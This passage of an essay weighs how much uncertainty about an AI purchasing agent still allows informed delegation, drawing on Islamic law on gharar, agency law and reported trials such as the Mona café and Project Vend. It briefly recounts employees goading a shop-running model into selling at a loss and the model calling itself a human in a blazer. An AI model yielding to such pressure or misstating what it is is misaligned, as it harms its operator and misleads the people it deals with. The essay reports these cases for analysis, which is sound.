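# How Much Uncertainty About an AI System's Behavior Still Permits Informed Delegation

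## What it means to delegate a decision to an AI system one cannot fully predict

Delegating means giving another person or system the authority to decide or act on one's behalf, within some scope. People have long delegated to clerks, brokers and lawyers. They now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as paying a bill or placing an order, rather than only giving advice. The person or firm that delegates is the principal. The company that supplies the AI system, and knows most about it, is the provider. Nobody, including the provider, can predict exactly what an AI agent will do in every situation, so the principal delegates under some uncertainty. It is far from obvious how much uncertainty a principal can accept and still make an informed choice.

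### A small importer

Suppose the owner of a small kitchenware importer has a few staff and spends too many evenings on purchase orders. She subscribes to an AI agent, connects it to her stock records and the firm's operating account, and authorizes it to reorder stock and pay suppliers. It will place about 400 orders a year, and she will not look at most of them before they go out.

Although the importer is invented, what she does is common. *How to use AI agents to handle marketing, meetings, invoices, and inventory* (Mukherjee, 2026) is for people who run a business alone. The purchasing-software firm Procurify finished converting its platform for mid-sized companies to AI agents in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026).

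A similar arrangement to hers has been running in public. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, in charge of hiring and supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in its sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. An Andon employee blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, saying that when old orders dropped out of the window, the agent ordered as if it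 had never placed them. Yet Mona had also arranged the electricity, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

In November the café was still not making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue. These reports give no failure rate, because they list the odd orders and leave out the sensible ones. A café with so few customers may also be losing money for reasons unrelated to those orders. The reports do still give a fair idea of the problems the importer may face.

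### Purchase, authorization, exposure

When the importer switches the agent on, she enters three relations. She buys a service from the provider, authorizes the agent to act, and exposes suppliers and staff, who have not agreed to this, to whatever the agent does.

The importer pays a fee for a service whose results she cannot foresee. Lawmakers have said little about this exchange. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law published for states to enact, covers the contracts that the importer's agent makes with her suppliers. Its official guide expressly excludes the relationship between the user of an automated system and the company that offers the system as a service, so any complaint she has against the provider falls under other law.

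A person can authorize an AI agent to act for her, but the AI agent does not take on the legal duties a human agent would. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American agency law, says that agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act for her and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. The agent thereby takes on duties, including loyalty and staying within the authority given. UNCITRAL's guide, by contrast, treats automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The importer gives her agent instructions, a password and perhaps a spending limit. A firm can hire a purchasing clerk without being able to predict him, largely because he owes it these duties and is liable for breaking them. The importer has no such protection from the agent itself, so she depends more on what she knows and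 on what she can claim from the provider.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines "intelligent delegation" more strictly, to include clear boundaries, accountability and some mechanism for establishing trust. That definition describes delegating well. The importer who gives a loose instruction and hopes for the best has also delegated, and we need to judge her case.

The importer can delegate only the authority she already has. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) states that a delegate gains no entitlement of its own and only exercises one that the principal already holds. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let software use their online accounts, likewise limits the agent to the account holder's existing privileges and requires that the account holder be able to withdraw the authorization. The importer may let an agent spend her money because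 it is hers, but she has no comparable claim on a supplier's production schedule or on the patience of the people in her warehouse.

So her consent, however well informed, does not protect them, and their protection has to come from somewhere else. Fortune (2026) reports that at Andon's shop in San Francisco, where another agent hired two workers, the company itself employs them and guarantees their pay. That arrangement protects the workers whether or not anyone understands the agent. Suppliers could negotiate something similar. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for contracts between businesses, though the European Law Institute has not adopted the text.

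### Three verdicts on one order

A delegation is valid when it has the effect the parties intend, which may be legal or moral. It is legally valid if courts will give the act its intended legal effect, such as binding the firm to an order. It is morally valid if the act no longer wrongs the person who permitted it. Whether the delegation was a sensible risk is a separate question of prudence.

Suppose the agent loses track of its earlier purchases and orders the same 2,000 mugs three times in a month, and the supplier, used to busy seasons, ships them all. In a state that has enacted the model law, the lack of human review does not by itself make the orders invalid (article 5). They count as the importer's orders because she uses the system for that purpose, even though she did not expect them (article 7). An optional provision, article 8, would stop the supplier from relying on an order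 if the importer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not. Here the supplier had no reason to suspect anything, so the orders stand.

Suppose the provider knew its agent tended to lose track of old orders and kept quiet to make the sale. The orders still bind her, but the provider has wronged her, because she never agreed to put her account at that risk. If the provider had told her plainly and she had shrugged and set no spending limit, she would have been careless, but nobody would have wronged her. Conversely, an arrangement can be excellent for her even though she never authorized it, as when a provider switches on automatic ordering without asking and saves her a good deal of money.

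Under article 8, a clear warning from the provider makes the importer's delegation better informed but also makes it harder for her to disown the order that the warning described. UNCITRAL's guide lists information about the system's design and operation among the factors that may affect what she could reasonably have expected, though it says this information may not be decisive if she could not readily understand it.

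In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) treat consent as morally valid when it succeeds in waiving a right, and they argue that the person giving it needs to understand only that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is consenting to. In one of their examples, patients can validly agree to take an experimental drug even though the purpose of the trial is to discover its risks, so valid consent does not require complete knowledge. In another, a patient who hears "May I draw your blood?" and imagines a doctor with a sketchpad has not agreed to a needle. Similarly, an importer who believes that an AI agent only drafts orders for her approval has not authorized it to send them. The hard cases lie between these examples, when she knows that the agent will send orders and pay for them but does not know how well it will do so.

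Simmons (1998) points out in *Forms and conditions* that binding consent must be voluntary and have acceptable content, as well as being informed, and that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however well the parties understood it. The importer is a competent adult, nobody is pressing her, and buying mugs is lawful, so only the knowledge condition is in doubt.

### What she does not know

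Her ignorance about the agent could take three forms, and they call for different remedies.

The importer may face a known failure rate. Suppose long records show that one order in a hundred goes wrong. Over a year of 400 orders, she should expect four bad ones. If errors strike independently, the chance of a year with none is 0.99 to the power of 400, a little under 2 percent, and the chance of more than eight is also about 2 percent. She cannot tell which orders will fail, but she can set money aside for the losses. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models delegation in a similar way. It measures an agent's competence as the fraction of its outputs that were right before anyone corrected them, and it keeps that number separate from the quality of the corrected work. If a warehouse manager fixes every third order without telling the importer, her books will make the agent look far better than it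 is. She also needs to know how much damage a failure can do, because the same rate of one in a hundred could describe orders with a surplus carton of mugs or orders that can empty the account and ruin the firm.

More often the failure rate is unknown, and she knows only that duplicate orders sometimes happen. Suppose she tries the agent on fifty orders and all fifty are fine. An agent that fails just under 6 percent of the time would still pass that trial about once in twenty tries, and at that failure rate about 23 of a year's orders would be bad. Her trial rules out a terrible agent, but the agent could still be almost anything from perfect to rather poor. More testing would narrow the range but takes more work.

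An AI system may also fail in ways nobody has thought of. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that mischievous employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that at one point it described itself as a human wearing a blue blazer. A careful owner might have listed bad haggling as a risk beforehand, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have listed the model's claim to be a human in a blazer. Testers cannot estimate the rate of such a failure in advance, because they have no category under which to count it.

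A failure that a principal never imagined may be routine to the provider. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted complaints from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Their answers covered only 14 of the 23 kinds, but when the same people read short written scenarios, at least one of them had experienced each kind. The study asked each person for a single incident, and only about half gave a specific one, so it does not show that users are ignorant of the other nine kinds. It does suggest that a principal's own list of worries will be shorter than the list someone could have given her. A provider can supply the missing items in a page of plain text, but it cannot warn her of failures that it has not imagined either.

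Vague instructions are a different problem from all of these. Anthropic told its shopkeeping model that the storeroom held about thirty of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this". Testing the model will not settle whether an order for fifty is excessive, because the owner has to decide that. Mona's instructions were looser still. According to Landymore, they amounted to running a profitable café, being friendly and working out the operational details, and on that wording the canned tomatoes were arguably within its authority. Mittal and colleagues regard some of this vagueness as unavoidable, since people delegate in ordinary language, which leaves the method open. Still, the importer can reduce vagueness on her own by writing "never more than forty", whereas she cannot reduce the agent's unreliability by describing it better. She has reason to start with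 the vagueness, because a failure rate such as "one order in a hundred goes wrong" has no definite meaning until she has decided how many mugs are too many.

With vagueness set aside, we can ask whether the importer still delegated knowingly if the agent's failure rate is known, if it is unknown, or if the agent may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. The amount of uncertainty matters, because an error rate of one in a hundred and one of one in three may deserve different answers even if she knows both precisely. It also matters which features of the agent's behavior are uncertain, because not knowing how it will phrase its emails is much less serious than not knowing whether it will stay within a spending limit.

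Muslim jurists argued for centuries over a similarly structured question about gharar, which is uncertainty about what an exchange will yield. Excessive gharar voids the exchange, but the jurists disagreed in detail about which kinds of ignorance count, how much of it a bargain can bear, and what the ignorance must be about. They were writing about sales and hire, so whether their answers fit an AI agent needs to be tested case by case.

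## What Muslim jurists meant by gharar and why they prohibited it

The prohibition of gharar rests mainly on a short report about the Prophet Muhammad in *Sahih Muslim 1513*, an entry in one of the most respected Sunni collections of such reports. In it, his companion Abu Hurayra relates that the Prophet forbade the pebble sale and the gharar sale. Abu Hurayra defined neither, so later jurists had to work out from examples what the ban covered, and never fully agreed.

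The pebble sale was a custom of pre-Islamic Arabia. A note to *Mishkat al-Masabih 2854*, the same report in a later collection, describes three versions. In one, the sale becomes binding when the buyer or the seller throws a stone. In another, the buyer gets whichever goods the stones land on. In the third, the buyer gets the land extending as far as a man can throw a stone.

The usual examples of a gharar sale come from al-Shafi'i (d. 820), founder of one of the four main Sunni schools of law. *Jami` at-Tirmidhi 1230* lists them as fish still in the water, birds in the sky and a slave who has escaped. (Slavery was lawful in the societies these jurists wrote for, and the runaway slave appears in nearly every discussion of gharar.) In each case the seller takes money for something he may never be able to hand over. A more complicated example is the sale of an unborn calf. Malik ibn Anas (d.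 795), founder of the Maliki school, objected that nobody knows whether the calf will be born at all, or whether it will be sound or deformed, male or female, although the price depends on all of this.

In the sale by touch, the buyer was sure to get a garment but did not know what it was like. Hammad (حماد), a law professor in Cairo, explains in *دراسة مقارنة في الغرر*, a comparative study of gharar, that the buyer touched the garment without unfolding it, or bought it in the dark, and that the touch bound him to the purchase.

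It is less certain that the Prophet laid down every rule on gharar that tradition credits to him. Islamic Law Blog's *Gharar* (2019) discusses a tradition whose alleged first transmitter was Ibn al-Musayyab (d. 715), a jurist of Medina. Scholars generally believe that maxims of this type began as one jurist's answer to a question and that later transmitters attributed them to the Prophet, though the commentary argues that this need not have happened here. This uncertainty does not affect the medieval debate, because the jurists took the prohibition as given and argued about what it meant.

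### What may be unknown

The jurist and philosopher Ibn Rushd (Averroes, d. 1198) traced gharar in sales to ignorance. A party may not know which item is being sold, what the goods or the price are like, how much of either there is, or when payment or delivery is due. He also may not know whether the goods exist, whether the seller can deliver them, or whether they will survive. Hammad illustrates the last case with a quotation from another jurist, in which the owner sells an animal that he last saw alive with its throat torn by a wolf, and it may die before the buyer reaches it.

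The date could be uncertain, as in a pre-Islamic sale where, on one account, payment fell due only when a pregnant camel had given birth and her calf had given birth in turn. An open price also counted as gharar. Hammad cites a Maliki manual that forbids sales "at today's price" or at whatever price a named person says. The list of uncertainties has changed little since. Razali (2008), in *Online Contract and the Issues of Gharar and Uncertainty*, takes a very similar one from the twentieth-century jurist al-Sanhuri: existence, delivery, kind, quantity and date.

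Rittenberg (2014), in *Gharar in Post-Formative Islamic Commercial Law*, studied how six jurists of the eleventh to thirteenth centuries reasoned about such cases: Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), al-Baji (d. 1081), al-Shirazi (d. 1083), al-Sarakhsi (d. 1090), Ibn Qudama (d. 1223) and Ibn Rushd. Rittenberg gives 1261 as the year of Ibn Rushd's death, which must be a mistake, since the philosopher died in 1198 and his grandfather, a jurist of the same name, in 1126.

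Rittenberg groups the uncertainty into three primary forms, which concern the delivery date, the quality and quantity of the goods, and the delivery itself. He also argues that uncertainty led to error in other branches of Islamic learning but helped jurists and traders make informed decisions in commercial law. One explanation is that a trader who notices a specific gap, such as a missing delivery date, knows what to ask for before he agrees, which he would not know from a general unease about the deal.

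Al-Qarafi (d. 1285), another Maliki jurist, drew a different distinction, between gharar and jahala. In his account, which Hammad reproduces, gharar in the strict sense is doubt about whether the buyer will get the thing at all, as in the sale of a bird in the air. Jahala is ignorance of what the thing is like when the buyer will certainly get it, as when a man sells whatever he has in his sleeve.

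Gharar and jahala can each occur without the other. The sale of a runaway slave involves gharar but not jahala if the buyer has a full description of the slave from before the escape, and it involves both if he doesn't. A buyer who can see a stone but can't tell whether it is glass or a ruby faces only jahala, because he will have the stone either way. Jurists often used the two words interchangeably, since both involve some kind of ignorance, but the distinction is still useful for the importer. Her subscription will certainly give her an ordering agent, but she doesn't know how well it orders, which looks like jahala. If she were paying for a particular result that the agent might never produce, she would face gharar as well.

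### Uncertainty or deception

Most classical definitions of gharar are based on an unknown outcome, but they differ on how doubtful the outcome has to be. Al-Kasani (d. 1191), a Hanafi jurist, defined gharar as a hazard in which existence and non-existence are equally likely. Several Shafi'i jurists defined it as wavering between two possibilities when the more feared one is more likely. Taken literally, neither definition would cover a small chance of failure. Hammad thinks nearly all the definitions describe the same danger, which comes from not knowing the outcome.

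He makes an exception for Ibn Hazm, the best-known jurist of the literalist Zahiri school. Ibn Hazm defined gharar as ignorance of the quantity and attributes of the goods at the time of the contract, regardless of any difficulty in delivering them. He therefore allowed the sale of a runaway slave or a stray animal, even if nobody knew where it was, as long as the seller already owned it. Similarly, a man may sell a fish that he has caught and put back in his pond. He may not sell a fish he has yet to catch, even if he is certain to catch it, but only because he does not own it yet.

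Ibn Hazm used gharar to mean roughly what al-Qarafi called jahala, and he considered al-Qarafi's clearest cases of gharar valid sales. They disagreed about what a buyer has to know. Ibn Hazm required the buyer to know what he was buying, but not whether he would receive it.

*A Critical Analysis of the Concept of Gharar in Islamic Financial Contracts* (Khanfar, 2016) departs further from the majority view. It proposes that gharar means misrepresentation and fraud, and that the usual reading of it as uncertainty or excessive risk needs to be checked against the Qur'an. Lyu, in a short account of the dispute, argues that the law has to permit a little gharar if it means uncertainty, because business always involves some, whereas all gharar is forbidden if it means deceit.

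The Arabic gives Khanfar some support, since lexicographers connect gharar with deception as well as danger, and one Maliki definition describes a sale whose outside deceives and whose inside nobody knows. There is some older precedent for the idea too. Al-Kasani, arguing against al-Shafi'i, pointed out that the Prophet's words might refer to either hazard or deception, and that a text with two possible meanings proves nothing.

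But the jurists had a separate word for deception, *ghurur*, and Hammad illustrates its use with another well-known report. The Prophet puts his hand into a heap of grain, finds it wet underneath and says that whoever cheats is not one of his followers. The grain was there, in a known amount, and the seller could deliver it, but he had hidden a defect. Hammad classes this as cheating, not gharar. The standard examples of gharar also fit badly with Khanfar's view, because the seller of a bird in the air is not deceiving the buyer, who can see it flying.

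If gharar means deception, a provider that tells the importer everything it knows about its agent's failures has removed the problem, however many failures there are. But if gharar means uncertainty, the problem may remain even after that disclosure.

### Why the jurists forbade it

Hanafi jurists emphasized the disputes that gharar can cause. If two people have not settled which item they mean, the seller can hand over one and the buyer can demand a better one of the same name, and nothing in their agreement shows who is right. Hammad quotes a standard Hanafi manual's rule that any ignorance leading to such a dispute invalidates the contract. The rule is fairly permissive, because plenty of ignorance never leads to a dispute. Razali notes that Hanafis accepted "all my property which is in this house" as a description of the goods because they considered the missing knowledge trivial.

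Other jurists were more concerned with one party gaining unfairly at the other's expense. The Qur'an forbids people to consume one another's wealth wrongfully, and the Maliki judge Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1148) held that gharar amounts to this. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) explained how it happens in a passage translated in *Towards an Objective Measure of Gharar in Exchange* (Al-Suwailem, 1999). The owner of a runaway slave sells him for much less than he is worth. If the buyer finds the slave, the seller complains that the buyer gambled with him and got the slave cheaply. If the slave is not found, the buyer complains that the seller took his money for nothing. Either way, one of them will resent the other, and one will have gained at the other's expense without giving anything in return.

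Ibn Taymiyya objected to getting wealth for nothing, not to risk itself. He wrote that God and the Prophet "did not prohibit every kind of risk", and that such gain would be wrong even in a transaction without risk.

Al-Suwailem, an economist, restates the point in terms of game theory. He argues that in a gharar sale one party can win only if the other loses, and the uncertainty tempts both to play because each hopes to win. He contrasts this with the *mudaraba*, a partnership in which one side puts up money and the other works with it. The jurists allowed this arrangement, which can be very risky but may profit both sides. His argument is persuasive for the sale of a runaway slave but less so for the sale by touch, since the buyer may unfold a garment well worth the price, in which case both gain. Al-Suwailem also cites the legal scholar Frank Vogel, who observes that the ban's reach depends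 on the purpose one assigns to it. Many risky transactions are valid if the aim is to prevent enmity, but far fewer are if the aim is to keep ignorance and non-existent goods out of contracts.

Another reason for the prohibition is to protect whichever party knows less. According to Razali's summary, Ibn Rushd found gharar where a seller is worse off because he does not know the price, the object, its quality or the time of delivery. The seller usually knows the goods better than the buyer, but not always. The owner of a runaway slave, for example, may be selling to someone who has just seen the slave in the next town.

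If this were the only reason for the prohibition, two equally ignorant people could make a gharar sale, and a few early authorities thought they could. Hammad reports that the judge Shurayh saw no harm in such a sale when both parties knew the same amount, and that Ibn Sirin (d. 729) was said to have taken the same view of selling runaway slaves. Later jurists mostly answered them by appealing to authority. One suggested that Ibn Sirin had never heard of the prohibition, and Ibn Hazm replied that no one's opinion counts against the Prophet's.

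A better answer comes from the rulings of Malik that *Recalibrating Takāful's Compass to Mālikī Sources* (Afridi, 2026) translates from the *Mudawwana*, an early compendium of Maliki law. In one, two men who owned a house together put it into a trust for themselves, on condition that the survivor would take the other's share. Both had agreed, and neither had an advantage, since neither knew who would die first. Malik still held the arrangement invalid because they had made a wager of it.

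Another passage in the *Mudawwana* concerns a fee for guaranteeing that goods will stay safe. Ashhab, a student of Malik, observed that if the guarantor had known the goods would perish, he would not have taken on the risk for twice the fee, and if the other man had known they would stay safe, he would not have paid a single dirham. They agree only because neither knows what will happen, and once the outcome is known, one of them has paid for nothing. On this reasoning, sharing all the available information does not make the contract valid, because both sides lack information that nobody has yet, and disclosure alone would not make an uncertain delegation valid for the same reason.

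### Sales, gifts and marriage

All these reasons concern trade, but jurists disagreed about whether the ban extended beyond it. In the twenty-fourth legal distinction of his book *al-Furuq*, al-Qarafi wrote that al-Shafi'i applied the ban to all dispositions, which would include gifts, alms, debt forgiveness, settlements, and divorces for which the wife pays, while Malik distinguished between kinds of disposition.

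According to al-Qarafi, Malik applied the ban to any disposition in which the parties bargain, mean to make wealth grow, or mean to acquire it. Al-Qarafi then sorts dispositions into classes. Pure exchange, such as a sale, must be free of gharar and jahala except where necessity customarily calls for some tolerance. Pure gifts may contain any amount of either, so a man can give away his runaway slave even though he cannot sell him.

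Al-Qarafi's reason is that someone who receives a gift has paid nothing. If the slave turns up, the recipient gains, and if not, he loses nothing, whereas a buyer would lose the price. Al-Qarafi adds that the law is meant to encourage generosity, and that people would give less if they could give only what they could fully describe. In Afridi's translation, the donor is the one who paid nothing, but in the Arabic text that Hammad reproduces it is the recipient, which better fits the comparison with a buyer.

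Marriage lies between the two. The Qur'an requires a husband to give his wife a dower, which makes marriage resemble an exchange, but people marry for affection and companionship, not for money. Malik therefore allowed slight but not great gharar in the dower. A husband could promise a slave without saying which one, because custom sets an average standard, but he could not promise a runaway slave or a stray camel, which have no such standard.

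Al-Qarafi sided with Malik and argued that the prophetic reports concern sales and similar dealings, so exempting gifts does not contradict them. Most jurists outside the Maliki school disagreed and required the thing given to be known, but they allowed more uncertainty in wills. According to Razali, all jurists accept a bequest of something that does not yet exist, such as the fruit a tree will bear, while Hammad says only that most do.

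Afridi's main claim about Distinction 24 is that the three marks decide a case, whatever the contract is called. Her best evidence is that Malik treated a gift made in the expectation of a return gift as a sale, so a runaway slave could not change hands that way. The marks also explain why two heirs who divide an inheritance by drawing lots are bound by the result, although the same procedure would be void in a sale. Each heir is only receiving a share of what he already owned.

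Afridi connects the third mark, acquiring wealth, with a ruling on hire. A traveler rents a mount and agrees to pay only if its owner gets him to a certain place by a certain day. Malik held this invalid because the owner might earn his full fee or nothing. Al-Qarafi cited no sources for his marks, so Afridi's matching of each one to passages in the *Mudawwana* is a reconstruction, as she acknowledges, but the rulings do not depend on it.

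The importer's subscription would count as an exchange under any of these tests, because she pays for it and does so to make money. A provider could not change that by calling the agent a free gift if only paying subscribers could get it.

Afridi makes this kind of argument about *takaful*, or Islamic insurance. Its defenders say that members donate to a common fund, so the Maliki tolerance for uncertain gifts covers them. The Sudanese jurist al-Darir (d. 2015), whose work did much to spread this defense, reasoned that members of a cooperative scheme want to help one another, not to profit. Afridi answers that motives are mixed and hard to establish, and that members pay contributions and may get nothing back, whereas the rule for gifts assumes that nobody can suffer such a loss. The mistranslation does not weaken this argument, because members of a takaful fund are its potential recipients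 and, unlike the man who is given a runaway slave, they have paid. She concludes that takaful belongs at best in the middle category with marriage, where only slight gharar is acceptable, and that many commercial versions are closer to a sale.

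## Where the jurists drew the line between tolerable and invalidating uncertainty

Jurists tolerated slight gharar in ordinary sales as well as in marriage. Ibn Rushd reported that all jurists considered a large amount of gharar unlawful and a small amount lawful. They disagreed about the sales in between, because some saw a great deal of gharar where others saw only a little. Ibn Hazm may have been an exception. Rittenberg found no passage in which Ibn Hazm recognized degrees of gharar, and Ibn Hazm wanted the parties to a deferred sale to fix delivery to the exact hour.

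*The Permissible Gharar (Risk) in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence* (Al-Saati, 2003) lists cases on which the jurists agreed. They tolerated the sale of a coat whose lining the buyer has not seen, or a house whose foundations he has not seen, and a month's rent even though months differ in length. They rejected the sale of an unborn animal without its mother, of whatever a diver brings up from his next dive, and of goods whose kind the seller does not name. The disputed sales include vegetables still in the ground, goods that are not present at the sale, unmeasured heaps of goods, and crops that ripen a few at a time.

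The jurists allowed the sale of a house whose foundations the buyer had not seen, even though bad foundations could bring it down. The importance of the unknown fact therefore cannot have been their only test.

### Tests for excess

Al-Baji, an eleventh-century Maliki jurist, gave a test that modern writers still quote. Gharar is slight if hardly any contract is free of it, and excessive if it so dominates a contract that people describe the contract by it. Buying a diver's next catch involves excessive gharar because most people would call it a bet on the dive. A house buyer may be unsure about the foundations, but that gharar isn't excessive because people don't describe buying a house as a bet on them.

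Al-Saati objects that the answer depends on who is describing the contract and will change with technology, period, society and taste. The test also relies on how people describe a contract, so it cannot correct traders who have grown used to a bad risk and may no longer notice it.

In a passage that Rittenberg translates, al-Baji sorted gharar by its legal consequences. The greatest degree voids the sale, as when someone buys unripe fruit that must stay on the tree. A lesser degree leaves the sale valid but forbids immediate payment. One of al-Baji's examples is the sale of a slave woman during the waiting period that shows whether she is pregnant. The least degree has no legal consequence, as with the chance that a slave will go mad or catch leprosy a year after the sale.

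Ibn Rushd and the Shafi'i jurist al-Shirazi also used delayed payment. They allowed an owner to sell a runaway slave if the owner knew where the slave was, but he could not take the price until the buyer had the slave. If he took it earlier and the sale fell through, the buyer's money would turn out to have been an interest-free loan. Delaying payment protects the buyer from paying for a slave he never receives, though it does not make delivery more likely.

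Al-Suwailem reports that jurists tolerated a risk if it was negligible, unavoidable and not sought for its own sake. He takes "negligible" to cover the size of the loss as well as its probability, and cites the theologian and jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) for the idea that a larger loss deserves attention even when it is less likely. A risk is unavoidable if a useful exchange would be impossible without it. It is not sought for its own sake if the parties hope for the outcome in which both gain, rather than the one in which one party profits from the other's bad luck.

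Islamic banks now have a written rule on gharar, Standard 31 of the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), which publishes religious standards for the industry. AAOIFI's *Controls on Gharar in Financial Transactions* quotes al-Baji's test for excessive gharar and adds a medium degree, on the reasoning that two extremes need a midpoint.

Pakistan's central bank has adopted the standard in amended wording. Under the State Bank of Pakistan's *Adoption of AAOIFI Shariah Standard No. 31*, gharar voids a contract only if all four of these conditions hold:

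- The contract is a commutative exchange or something similar.
- The gharar is excessive.
- It concerns the main thing being exchanged.
- No recognized need justifies it.

Writers usually credit this four-part test to al-Darir, the Sudanese jurist who defended takaful. The requirement of an exchange follows the distinction between sales and gifts that al-Qarafi attributed to Malik. The requirement about the main object explains why a farmer may sell a pregnant ewe with her unborn lamb but not the lamb alone. Need is a narrow exception that applies only when refusing the contract would cause severe hardship and there is no permissible way to achieve the same purpose. The example given is commercial insurance where no takaful is available.

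Whether gharar is excessive remains a matter of judgment. Under the State Bank's wording, it is excessive when it dominates the contract and could lead to a dispute, as judged by the custom of the place and time. Medium gharar, which covers underground goods and ju'ala (the promise of a reward for a stated result), does not affect validity. In practice, it therefore has the same effect as minor gharar, whereas al-Baji's middle level delayed the payment. The State Bank's medium category seems to exist mainly to settle some old disputes in the contract's favor.

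Custom has moved the line in at least one place. The Maliki manual that Hammad cites forbids a sale "at today's price", but the State Bank's text permits a sale at the day's market price or closing price, probably because anyone can now look up a closing price, so the parties have little to dispute.

### Green dates and red dates

The date harvest is one example of how jurists applied such tests. In several reports, the Prophet forbids the sale of fruit on the tree until its soundness appears, or until it colors. To apply this in an orchard, the jurists divided the growth of a date into seven stages: the white blossom, the green fruit, its turning red, then yellow, then dusky, the soft fresh date, and the dried date. Most jurists allowed sales from the red or yellow stage, well before the fruit had finished ripening.

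This rule covers the fruit of a particular orchard. In a *salam* sale, the buyer pays in advance for a stated quantity and quality of dates, and a seller whose own crop fails can buy replacements in the market. All the schools in Rittenberg's study except the Hanafis therefore allowed salam even when the dates did not yet exist.

Jurists had several objections to selling green dates that would stay on the palm. Ibn Rushd wrote that most damage strikes before the fruit ripens. Al-Shirazi considered the gharar needless, because the buyer could wait. Al-Baji thought the only reason to buy so early was the lower price, which the buyer got by accepting a high chance of losing fruit. In a medieval letter from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old Jewish documents, a merchant similarly warns his son not to pay in full for unharvested flax, even at a reduced price.

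The jurists knew that a storm or blight could still destroy the dates after they turned red and before the harvest. Al-Baji disregarded that danger because by then damage has become unlikely, the buyer can judge the quality by looking, and the fruit is already of some use, which gives him a reason to buy besides the discount. Al-Baji accepted the remaining danger because he held that no contract can be completely free of gharar.

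Red dates therefore meet all three of the conditions that al-Suwailem reports. Green dates meet none of them, because the damage is likely, the buyer could avoid it by waiting, and the gamble is what makes the price attractive. The three conditions need not go together in other sales. A buyer could face a small risk that he could easily have avoided, or a large one that nobody can avoid, and we cannot tell from the dates how to judge those sales.

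A buyer may purchase the same green dates if he picks them at once, because there is no time for anything to happen to them. He may also buy them along with the palms. Rittenberg guesses that this is allowed because the fruit is too small a part of the bargain for its uncertainty to matter. The dates are equally unripe in each case, so the jurists must have judged gharar partly by what else the buyer gets and how long he has to wait.

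They also had to decide how many dates must be ripe before a sale could begin, since nobody wanted to inspect every palm. Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali, held that if one palm had ripe fruit, the owner could sell all the dates of that variety in the same orchard. Al-Baji and al-Shirazi extended this to other varieties of date, and the Malikis extended it to neighboring orchards, since a wall that marks ownership doesn't affect when the dates are safe. Ibn Rushd added that the rest must ripen soon afterwards.

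The Hanafi al-Sarakhsi rejected all of this, arguing that the others were selling something that did not exist by attaching it to something that did. The others replied that selling dates one by one would be an intolerable burden. This is essentially a dispute about sampling, and the importer will face it after her fifty trial orders. If those orders were all for mugs, she can infer something from them about next month's mugs, but she may be less sure what she can infer about a first order of glassware from abroad.

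### A herd of cows and a field of carrots

Jurists disagreed about milk for similar reasons. Al-Sarakhsi forbade the sale of milk still in the udder because nobody can tell whether the udder holds milk, blood or air, and because new milk will mix with the milk already sold. The buyer would keep demanding more milk than the seller would agree to give.

Al-Baji and Ibn Rushd, however, allowed a farmer to sell the milk of a known herd for a fixed number of days if people knew roughly how much such animals gave. Al-Baji cited an earlier Maliki, Asbagh, who held that selling the milk of one animal involves the same kind of gharar as selling the milk of many, but more of it. When one animal in a herd gives less than usual, another makes up for it, so the total hardly changes. The buyer can therefore predict the total he is paying for, even though he cannot predict how much any one animal will give.

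The importer could use the same reasoning to budget for about four bad orders in 400. The reasoning depends on the cows going dry separately, because a large herd is no protection against a disease that dries up every cow. A single AI agent places all 400 of the importer's orders, so a flaw such as forgetting old purchases could spoil many of them in the same month. Before she relies on an average, she needs some reason to think the errors will not occur together.

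A buyer of carrots, onions or radishes still in the ground can see the leaves but not the part he wants. Malik allowed them to be sold this way. Al-Baji considered them ripe when each root was complete, separable and useful, or when it came up without rot. Ibn Qudama and the Shafi'is required the seller to pull them up first, because otherwise the buyer was paying for something he had neither seen nor had described to him. The Hanafis could be more lenient, since they gave anyone who bought unseen goods the right to reject them on inspection.

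Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), a student of Ibn Taymiyya, sided with Malik. He argued that experienced growers can judge a root from its leaves, and that forcing the owner to dig up the whole field at once would ruin much of the crop. More generally, he held that people who know the trade, not jurists, should decide whether a sale involves gharar. The jurist's job is to say what God has permitted and forbidden.

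This division of labor is sensible up to a point. A jurist who has never grown carrots will probably overestimate the uncertainty, and al-Sarakhsi's doubts about the udder would have surprised a dairy farmer. But a grower who knows that one row in twenty usually turns out badly may be no better placed than the jurist to decide whether that is too many. Growers also sell carrots, so they have a reason to call the risk small. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, since the people who know most about an agent usually work for its provider. The importer would want their figures, but she should be slower to accept their opinion of what is tolerable.

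### Can a number settle it?

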